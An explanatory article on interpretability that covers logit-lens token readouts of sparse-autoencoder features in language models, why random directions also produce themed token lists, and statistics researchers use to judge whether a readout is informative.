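# Logit-lens token readouts of learned features, and why their sign is hard to read on neutral prompts

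## What is a token readout of a learned feature?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. It represents the text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many directions in the space of these vectors correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket. They call a learned direction of this kind a feature. A token readout is a standard way to describe a feature. It lists the words and word fragments whose scores the feature raises most, and usually also those whose scores it lowers most.

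Token readouts are popular partly because computing one takes a single matrix multiplication and doesn't require running the model on any text. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, offers search over some 50 million directions and shows each feature's top tokens alongside examples of text that activates it. The research group EleutherAI uses the same kind of list to improve the feature explanations that its software writes automatically. How informative such a list is depends on where its numbers come from, and explaining that requires some detail about how a language model produces a prediction.

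### From the residual stream to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers.

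Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream on its way into a layer, and normalisation steps are left aside, the layer's output is

x′ = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Each layer in this formula adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution, so a researcher can ask what any single contribution did.

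After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change these probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable.

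### The logit lens

The model itself applies the unembedding matrix W_U only to the final vector. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied it to earlier ones and called the method the logit lens. It takes the residual stream partway through the model, normalises it, multiplies it by W_U as if no further layers existed, and shows which tokens score highest.

nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper that introduced its successor, GPT-3. At the words "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million". The later layers moved to a comma, and the correct continuation was "billion". After "an aut", an early favourite was "oreceptor", which gave way further up to the correct "oregressive". The very first layers often produced nonsense under the lens. After that came tokens that at least had the right part of speech, then better guesses, and the distribution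 was often close to the final one well before the last layer.

The design of a transformer does not guarantee this. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same predictions, and the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Layers add to the stream, so it is easiest for a layer to leave the vector unchanged. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models.

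### From whole states to single weights

A hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have written up to that point. W_U acts on a sum term by term, so it can also be applied to a single term. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied it to the terms written by feed-forward blocks. Each block holds thousands of fixed pairs of key and value vectors. The match between each key and the incoming vector sets a coefficient, and the block adds the corresponding value vector, multiplied by that coefficient, to the residual stream.

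The effect on a token's logit is then the dot product of the token's row with the value vector, multiplied by the coefficient. The dot product is the same for every input. The coefficient varies with the input but is the same for every token, so the ranking of tokens depends only on the value vector, and a researcher can compute it without any input. One value vector in GPT-2 gave "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another gave "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words.

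Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. Excluding patterns of stop words and punctuation, 36.7% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors fitted a concept, compared with 11.8% for the output of a whole feed-forward block. Splitting the block's output into value vectors evidently made the tokens easier to interpret, although random vectors also produced some apparent patterns. In the same year, *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weights, including the feed-forward keys and the attention matrices, where it yields scores for pairs of tokens.

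### Sparse autoencoders

Value vectors are already part of the model, but a model's own parts are often poor units for describing what it does. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. To find these directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on vectors recorded from the trained model.

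An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model vector x into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b and b_dec are learned constants. The list z is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Training rewards rebuilding x accurately and penalises the total size of the activations, so only a few entries of z are nonzero at any token.

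The function σ is usually the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or a variant such as JumpReLU, which also sets small positive numbers to zero. SAE activations are therefore never negative, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Apart from the constant b_dec, the decoder rebuilds x only by adding feature directions.

Each feature has its own column in W_enc, the encoder vector, and its own row in W_dec, the decoder vector. The dot product of x with the encoder vector, plus a constant, determines how active the feature is. The SAE multiplies the decoder vector by this activation and adds the result to its reconstruction of x. Researchers say as shorthand that a feature reads from the residual stream through its encoder vector and writes to it through its decoder vector, but the model's own layers do the writing, and the SAE only splits the result into parts. Lee,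 Bang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Query Lens* that the encoder vector shows which inputs switch a feature on, whereas the decoder vector shows which outputs the feature promotes. A token readout uses the decoder vector, which is the feature's output direction, d.

### Deriving the readout

Suppose an SAE reads the residual stream at some layer and one of its features has activation a. The stream then contains a·d plus a remainder, and multiplication by W_U gives

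W_U·x = a·(W_U·d) + W_U·(remainder)

The vector W_U·d has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token t is its logit weight, w_t, the dot product of d with that token's row of W_U. Each extra unit of activation adds w_t to the logit of t. Lee and colleagues note that the activation scales all the weights equally, which preserves their order, so the same ranked list of tokens applies at every level of activation.

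Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and d is (1, 0.5). If the rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "tea", (1, 1) for "coffee" and (−1, 0) for "Ohio", the logit weights are 2, 1.5 and −1. At an activation of 3, the feature adds 6 to the logit of "tea" and 4.5 to that of "coffee", and subtracts 3 from that of "Ohio", so "tea" still gets the largest increase.

To make a readout, a researcher takes d from the decoder, may apply a fixed version of the model's final normalisation, multiplies by W_U, and sorts the scores. Most recipes skip the normalisation. For example, *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) multiplies decoder vectors for features of the smallest GPT-2 directly by W_U. Bricken and colleagues approximate the normalisation. Their SAE worked on activations inside a feed-forward block, so they first multiply d by the weights that carry those activations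 into the residual stream. They then remove the mean, apply a fixed rescaling, and multiply by W_U. Finally, they shift all the scores equally so that the median is zero, which doesn't change the softmax output.

Reading w_t as the real change in a token's logit takes two assumptions.

The first is that later layers leave the vector unchanged. A feature in the middle of a model writes into a stream that many more blocks will read, and those blocks may respond to it. Lee and colleagues make this precise with calculus. For a small change in the activation, the change in the logits is

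W_U · [product over later layers of (I + J_M)(I + J_A)] · d

where I leaves a vector as it is, and J_A and J_M describe how the output of an attention or feed-forward block shifts when its input shifts a little. Multiplying out the brackets for a single later layer gives four terms: I, J_A, J_M and J_M·J_A. Each is a route by which the feature can reach the output. With three later layers there are 64 routes. The logit lens keeps the one that consists of I alone, and the assumption is that the others contribute little. For a feature in the last layer no other routes exist, and the assumption holds exactly. Further down it is an empirical matter, and newer tools try to do without it. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), for example, puts an average of the later layers' response, taken over a thousand prompts, in place of I.

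The second assumption is that the final normalisation amounts to a fixed scaling. In GPT-2 this step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. A fixed matrix can reproduce the subtraction and the multiplication. The spread depends on the whole vector, including the feature's own contribution, but a readout treats it as a constant. Dar and colleagues defend leaving normalisation out on the ground that it changes the magnitude of an update and not its direction. That is true of the division but only roughly true of the other two operations, and omitting them can reorder the token list.

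### Reading a feature dashboard

The following lists come from a Neuronpedia page for a feature in layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2 model. The feature is active on 0.634% of tokens.

| Highest logit weights | | Lowest logit weights | |
|---|---|---|---|
| )— | 1.97 | .", | −0.90 |
| — | 1.69 | backtick, full stop | −0.72 |
| — | 1.44 | two backticks | −0.67 |
| ) | 1.29 | mathemat | −0.66 |
| !) | 1.28 | .''. | −0.62 |
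| )-- | 1.25 | ''. | −0.62 |
| – | 1.25 | inav | −0.59 |
| a rarer long dash | 1.21 | one backtick | −0.59 |
| -- | 1.20 | streng | −0.56 |
| ) | 1.19 | Anth | −0.56 |

Entries that look identical are separate vocabulary items, one of them probably with a space in front. All ten tokens on the positive list are dashes or closing brackets, which suggests that the feature raises the chance of ending or breaking off an aside. The negative list is much harder to interpret. Six of its ten entries involve quotation marks or backticks, which may mean something, but the other four are fragments of unrelated words. Bloom and Lin remark that a feature's positive and negative lists rarely both make sense. Sometimes the imbalance is extreme. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, also on Neuronpedia, the positive list begins with two versions of "Dashboard" at 2.17 and 2.16, while no weight on the negative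 side falls below −0.36.

If both assumptions hold, the weights also show how the feature changes the relative probabilities of tokens. The weight for ")—" is 2.63 higher than the weight for "mathemat", so one unit of activation makes ")—" about 14 times as likely relative to "mathemat", and two units make it about 190 times as likely.

Twenty tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of 50,257, so a dashboard also has a histogram of all the logit weights. Unlike the lists, the histogram shows whether the top tokens stand apart from the rest of the vocabulary or are just the end of a smooth tail. For a typical feature, it looks like a bell curve with a few outliers. In Bloom and Lin's example, a feature in layer 8, the positive outliers point to statistics and the negative ones are unreadable. The histogram for the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined has two humps. Most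 tokens form a large hump around zero, and Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them form a much smaller one far to the right.

### Steering and ablation

A readout is a calculation on the model's weights, whereas steering tests a feature in the running model. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's output direction d to the residual stream x, giving x + α·d, and lets the remaining layers run. The number α is the dose, and a negative dose pushes the stream the opposite way. Geva and colleagues did something similar with value vectors. They used token readouts to pick ten vectors with themes such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

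Ablation sets an active feature's activation to zero, then runs the rest of the model. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) uses the usual method to switch off features linked to copyrighted text. It encodes x with the SAE, sets the chosen activation a to zero, decodes, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, x − x̂. The result is x − a·d, where d is the feature's decoder direction, so ablation is the same as steering with a dose of −a. It changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

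Bricken and colleagues checked the readout of their Arabic-script feature by ablation. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting a full stop, and the effects were larger where the feature had been more active. This agreed with the readout, but their model had only one layer, so the first assumption could hardly fail.

In larger models the two kinds of evidence can disagree, and researchers use separate names for the effects they measure. A feature's direct effect is its effect on the output through the unembedding alone, which is what a readout describes. Steering and ablation measure its total effect, which also includes everything that later layers do in response. In their survey, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rate projection onto the vocabulary as needing little computation but giving only correlational evidence, and interventions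 as giving strong evidence but needing a lot of computation.

A dashboard usually shows only the readout computed directly from the feature's vector and the unembedding matrix W_U. This leaves two questions. The first is whether the list is informative at all, since W_U turns any vector into a ranking of tokens. On Neuronpedia, a GPT-2 feature with no known activations still has a positive list of ten opening brackets. The second is whether the feature pushes the model's output towards or away from the tokens at the top of its list, once the effects of the rest of the model are included.

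## Why does every direction produce a token list?

Multiplying W_U by any vector v of the right length gives one score per token, and sorting those scores always gives a top ten, whether v is a learned feature or random numbers. Even if v is all zeros, every token scores zero and the software prints ten of them in whatever order it uses to break ties. So the existence of a list is no evidence about a feature. Any evidence can only come from which tokens appear and how far their scores stand out, and judging that requires knowing what a meaningless vector would produce.

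Researchers often leave out the comparison with random vectors. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) prints the top tokens of its SAE features to "qualitatively verify" that they encode coherent concepts, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats a feature's top 20 tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role". Both may be right about many of their features, but some random vectors would pass the same inspection.

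### How high chance scores go

If the entries of v are independent draws from a normal distribution, each token's score also follows a normal distribution over repeated draws. Suppose for now that the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are independent of one another, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any single token then has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of scoring above 4.2, but the largest of the 50,257 scores averages about 4.2 and the tenth largest about 3.55. A top token 4.2 standard deviations above the mean may look extraordinary on a histogram, but a random vector produces one that high on average. A larger vocabulary raises the expected maximum slightly, to about 4.6 for the 256,000 tokens of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

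The same arithmetic applies to methods that name a feature after its nearest token. These usually measure nearness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, the cosine between a random vector and an unrelated row of W_U has a standard deviation of about 0.036. The nearest of 50,257 unrelated rows would then have a cosine of about 0.15, or an angle of 81 degrees, so the token nearest to a random vector is almost perpendicular to it.

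*VASAE* (2026) trains an SAE so that its features lie close to single tokens. It names each feature after its nearest token and reports the cosine between the two as separate evidence for the name. Every feature gets a name, but only features close to a token have a high cosine.

### Why some chance lists have a theme

If tokens' scores were independent of one another, a token list would almost never have a theme. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* classed 1,873 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, or 3.7%, as "-ing" verbs. Ten tokens picked independently would include four or more of them about three times in 10,000.

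Scores are not independent, however, because tokens that a model uses in similar ways have similar rows in W_U. A token's row determines which internal states make the model predict it, and words that fit the same contexts need to be predicted from the same states. Similar rows have similar dot products with any v. If v is a normally distributed random vector, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine similarity of their rows.

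A small model shows what this does to a list. Take a cluster of 100 related tokens whose rows have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. Half the variance of their scores is then common to the whole cluster, and the score of token t is

score_t = √½ · S + √½ · e_t

where S is a single draw from a standard normal distribution that all 100 tokens share, and e_t is a separate draw for each token. Taken alone, every token still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exactly as before. About a dozen of 50,257 independent tokens would score above 3.5, so 3.5 is roughly the score needed to reach the top ten. The table shows how many of the 100 related tokens clear it for different values of S. The last column supposes that the whole vocabulary consists of 500 such clusters, and gives the chance that at least one of them gets a shared draw that high.

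| Shared draw S | Cluster tokens expected above 3.5 | Chance that one of 500 clusters draws at least S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | certain |
| 2 | 0.2 | almost certain |
| 3 | 2.6 | 49% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 11% |
| 4 | 17 | 1.6% |

The cluster contributes almost no tokens when the shared draw is 0, but about 17 when it is 4, enough to fill a top ten by itself. A draw that high is rare for any one cluster, but a vocabulary has many clusters, and the list shows whichever scored highest. In this model, about one random vector in nine puts seven or more related tokens above the threshold. The cluster size and the choice to make half the variance shared are arbitrary, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate a rate for any real model.

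Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, drew random vectors with 1,280 independent normal entries and, for each, listed the ten GPT-2-large tokens whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so these embeddings are also the rows of W_U. Marks showed the lists for three vectors. In one, many of the tokens were present-tense verbs in the third person singular. The other two had no obvious common meaning. Marks checked one pair of tokens from one of those two lists, "female" and "alt", and their embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.06. Marks estimated that perhaps 20% of random vectors give a list with a visible theme.

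That figure is a rough impression from one model, and Marks did not say how many vectors it was based on or what counted as a theme. Ranking by cosine also removes the effect of row length, which an ordinary readout keeps. The true share for an ordinary readout could easily be half or double that.

Marks also sketched a reason to expect mostly hodgepodges, while warning that it might be badly wrong. If tokens are clustered by meaning, a random vector's scores should vary more within each cluster than the averages vary between clusters, so the highest scores should belong to stray tokens from many clusters. The model above also gives a hodgepodge as the typical list. It explains the exceptions too, since the highest of 500 shared draws averages about 3 and is occasionally high enough to bring up a whole group of tokens together.

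### Structure in the output matrix

A random vector has no content, so any theme in its token list comes from the unembedding matrix, W_U. Two papers from 2026 study this matrix alone, without running the model on any text, and find a lot of readable structure in it.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. This standard technique breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix responds to a vector along it. Each direction also comes with a score for every token, so it has a top-token list like a feature's. Miyashita read the top 20 tokens for the 30 strongest directions in each model. One direction in Gemma gave "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly" and "inevitably". Another gave English words spelt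 with the long s of old printing, and another French plural adjectives. GPT-OSS had a direction for software terms such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". Several of Qwen's directions collected Korean characters that had a script in common and little else. (The decomposition does not fix which end of a direction is the top.)

These directions matter for random vectors because W_U amplifies some of them far more than others. A random vector points equally in all directions on average, but each direction contributes to the spread of the scores in proportion to the square of its singular value. In Gemma the largest singular value is 3.82 times the next, so the strongest direction contributes about 15 times as much as the second. In Qwen the largest is 5.92 times the next, so the strongest direction contributes about 35 times as much. Token lists from random vectors therefore lean towards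 the tokens at the ends of a few dominant directions, and many of those tokens form recognisable groups. Some of this dominance doesn't affect the lists, because a direction that raises all tokens equally leaves their order unchanged.

Miyashita also scored how tightly each group of 20 tokens clustered, using the average cosine similarity between their rows. The average over 30 directions was 0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.39 for Gemma, with a maximum of 0.88 for Gemma. The lower averages are hard to interpret because randomly chosen rows can have an average cosine above zero. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the rows in the smallest GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean, so two rows picked at random there have an average cosine of at least 0.27. In a matrix like that, a group score of 0.25 would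 not indicate clustering.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, look for structure in W_U by training an SAE on its rows instead of on the model's activations. The SAE rebuilds each row as the average row plus a combination of at most 256 directions from a shared set, with a small remainder. In Qwen3.5-2B, for example, the row for "bug" combines directions related to insects and to software defects. To test whether such directions carry meaning, the researchers used them to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word in a sentence. With eight directions per sense, they reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when they chose the directions using shuffled labels.

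The shared directions are a realistic counterpart to the shared draw S. When a vector happens to line up with one of them, the logits of all tokens that share that direction rise. A token can also belong to several groups, so a vector can raise "bug" along with either insect words or error-message words.

The unembedding matrix W_U can also determine the language of a list. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studied SAE features for informal speech and found one that distinguished informal Russian and ranked outside the top 100 for English and Hebrew. Yet its top readable tokens were English words, including "amazing", "fantastic", "good" and "VERY". The paper attributes this to a systematic English bias in the unembedding matrix. That is plausible, but with only one feature, we can't rule out that the feature writes something less specific to Russian than its activations suggest. He et al. found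 a similar dependence in lenses fitted to text, such as the Jacobian lens. They fitted one lens on English text and one on Chinese, then applied both to the same internal states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while refitting in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. The plain logit lens requires no fitting, but it uses W_U, which the model learned from its training text.

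### Common words and rare ones

Word frequency is another source of chance patterns. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced part of the effect to a learned bias in GPT-2 and in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales its input and then adds a constant vector, the bias β. This adds a fixed amount to each token's logit on every input, equal to the dot product of the token's row with β. The paper found that the bias raises the probability of common words and lowers that of rare ones. In GPT-2, over a sample of 300,000 tokens of text, the fixed amount has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency.

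Whether this affects a readout depends on how the readout is computed. Multiplying a feature's output direction by W_U leaves β out, but passing the direction through the whole of GPT-2's final normalisation adds β and gives every feature's list the same push towards common words. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights in training, and found that gradients close to zero in length all gave lists resembling that of the zero vector. The normalisation divides by the vector's spread, after adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. For a tiny vector that constant dominates, so the rescaled vector stays near zero and β alone determines the token ranking. Scaling the gradients to a standard length beforehand gave more lists related to the word in question. Many newer models, including Gemma 2, have no β in their final normalisation.

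Leaving out β does not remove frequency altogether. The 2023 paper also found that word frequency corresponds to a direction among the rows themselves, so any vector with a component along that direction favours common words or rare ones. The effect is easiest to see when the lens is applied to complete vectors. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the most frequent tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applied the lens to vectors that summarise a whole text. For one text, the top six tokens from a Mistral model were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". After the paper's filter was applied, the list contained "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

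These common tokens are not always noise. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) found that the tokens lying unusually close to a large number of internal states are frequent words that vary with the context, which a model can reasonably predict often. A list full of function words may thus describe the state correctly without indicating its topic.

Rare tokens get onto lists for a different reason, the length of their rows. For a random vector, the standard deviation of a token's score is proportional to the length of its row, so tokens with long rows are more likely to get extreme scores, both positive and negative. A row 30% longer than average makes a token about 15 times as likely to score above 3.5. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows that the longest rows in the smallest GPT-2 tend to belong to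 improbable tokens. Many of these are "glitch tokens", such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which entered the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text.

The paper measured the consequence by projecting the rows onto the weights of GPT-2's 144 attention heads. On average, the rank correlation between a row's length and the length of its projection was 0.73, so tokens with long rows scored highly for almost every head, regardless of what the head does. Scaling all rows to the same length changed the correlation to about −0.39. The paper therefore recommends subtracting the average row and then scaling before reading top tokens.

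Undertrained tokens behave differently in some newer models, where their rows are unusually short. Miyashita's glitch-token score essentially measures row size, and suspect tokens score lowest. Reserved entries that GPT-OSS never uses score about 0.63, compared with an average of 9.95. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 5,885 tokens (3.87% of the vocabulary) score well below the rest, and many of them share almost exactly the same minimum score. Rows this short seldom produce an extreme logit-lens score, so these tokens should rarely appear in a chance list. Fragments like "SolidGoldMagikarp" at the top of a list are therefore a warning sign in GPT-2, but a Qwen list without them could still be due to chance.

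### The reader's contribution

A person who sees ten tokens looks for something they share, and there are many traits they could share. Some classes of token are so broad that their members turn up in most lists by chance. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* counts 33,135 GPT-2 tokens that begin with a space and 16,777 that begin with a capital letter. Ten tokens chosen at random would include, on average, between six and seven that begin with a space and about three that begin with a capital.

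Any one narrower class is unlikely to appear by chance, but a reader who has not fixed a theme in advance will accept any of them. Ten independent tokens would include four "-ing" verbs about three times in 10,000. If a reader would accept any of 300 classes of that size (plural nouns, surnames, medical terms and so on), about one list in ten would contain a match, and even more would because related tokens rise together. Fragments also make a theme easier to find, because a piece like "inav" or "streng" can belong to several words, and a reader is likely to choose the one that fits.

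Fixing the theme beforehand removes most of this freedom. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studied vectors from models fine-tuned to behave either riskily or safely. At each layer from 20 to 29, the researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens related to risk or to safety, depending on the model. Many layers passed, and the top tokens for the safe model included words for caution in several languages. Vectors from the paper's other tasks did not appear interpretable. The researchers did the rating themselves and knew what they were looking for, so the counts may be too high. But they did not find a theme in every list, which counts in the method's favour.

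Automatic explanations have the same weakness. The usual procedure is to give a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly, sometimes with the feature's top tokens, and ask for a description. The model nearly always supplies one, as a test on networks with random weights shows.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on openly available Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomized versions. The first had the weights from the very start of training. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained matrices that read tokens in and score them at the output.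 As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. It then saw the description alongside passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature, which is easier when the description is good. At 6.9 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

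The random networks' features were much simpler. Most responded to only one or a few tokens, and unlike the trained model's features, they did not become more varied in later layers. One fired on "trainers" and another on "Fest". Such features can arise without training the network because each token enters it as its own fixed vector, and random layers largely preserve the differences between these vectors. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "trainers" even deep in a random network.

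Some of the descriptions went well beyond the evidence. One random-network feature's strongest examples were all the token "Stark", in phrases such as "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". The explaining model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another feature fired on the fragment "lat", and its description covered common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", which applies to nearly any text.

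Heap and colleagues scored descriptions of the text that activates a feature, not of the tokens it promotes, so their result doesn't carry over directly to readouts. When they replaced every matrix with random weights, W_U had no related rows, so its token lists should nearly always be unrelated tokens. When they kept the trained W_U, its clusters of related rows remained, so a feature could have a readable list even though the earlier layers had learned nothing. The study also doesn't show that the features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They claim that a good average score does not establish that an SAE has found something the model learned.

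Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested random directions more directly by randomising parts of the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged. In one version, the decoder vectors were random and stayed fixed during training. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, training could move each decoder vector as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed. They drew the random vectors either with all directions equally likely, as in Marks's check, or to match the uneven distribution of the model's activations. The matched draw is a more demanding comparison, because real features also lie mostly where the activations do.

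For Gemma 2 2B, a language model given descriptions of a soft-frozen SAE's features predicted which passages would activate them with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The random versions reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. For one common type of SAE, the fully trained version captured 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the version with fixed random decoder vectors 58%.

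A readout depends only on the decoder vector, so if that vector is random and fixed, the feature's token list is due to chance, even if people can easily describe the text that activates the feature. This is less clear for soft-frozen features, because a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of up to 0.6 times its length in a learned direction, which may be enough to change the top tokens. Korznikov et al. and Heap et al. scored activating text, not token lists, so Marks's informal 20% remains the most direct estimate of how often a random direction produces a list with a theme.

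## When does a token list say something about the feature?

A token list is informative if a meaningless vector would be unlikely to produce one like it. Researchers usually test this indirectly, by measuring properties that meaningful lists should have, mainly how far the top tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary and how closely they resemble one another. These measures need only the logit weights, so researchers can compute them for every feature of an SAE with little compute.

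### The shape of the whole distribution

Three standard statistics summarise the histogram of a feature's logit weights. The standard deviation σ measures how widely the weights spread around their mean μ. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the other two are

skewness = (1/V) Σ_t ((w_t − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_t ((w_t − μ)/σ)⁴

Skewness is positive when the right tail is the longer one and negative when the left tail is. The fourth power makes extreme weights count far more than ordinary ones, so kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. (Some papers subtract the 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.)

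If a feature's weights on GPT-2's 50,257 tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving 50 of them to 10 raises the skewness from 0 to 0.8 and the kurtosis from 3 to 10.7, although 99.9% of the weights haven't changed. Moving them to −10 instead gives the same kurtosis and a skewness of −0.8. A histogram with two equal humps, centred on 2 and −2, has a standard deviation of 2.2, a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of only 1.7.

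*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used these statistics to sort neurons by their effect on the vocabulary. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small group of related tokens and leave the rest mostly unchanged, which gives high kurtosis and positive skewness. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, so their skewness is negative. Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower another, which gives high variance. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* applied the scheme to SAE features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and added a fourth class.

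| Class | Statistics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07 | Feature 5382 raises verbs ending in "-ing" |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | A feature with a long left tail, which may lower tokens with the wrong spacing or capitals for the context |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Feature 4467 raises tokens that do not begin with a space |
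| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Features that raise closing brackets or closing quotation marks |

Feature 4467 shows why the whole distribution of token scores matters. Its dashboard gives little idea of what it does, because its effect is visible only in a histogram that separates tokens with a leading space from tokens without one. A feature like this shifts the scores of many thousands of tokens by a modest amount, and the top ten are an arbitrary sample of them.

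The boundaries between the classes are blurry. Bloom and Lin were unsure whether suppression features are distinct from partition features, and they gave no exact thresholds or counts for each class. Thresholds in other work vary widely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined neurons with a kurtosis above 10, whereas *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), which studied a different kind of neuron, used an excess kurtosis of about 231 to separate prediction and suppression neurons from partition neurons. The 2025 paper also found that the size of the skewness and the kurtosis are closely correlated in practice, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

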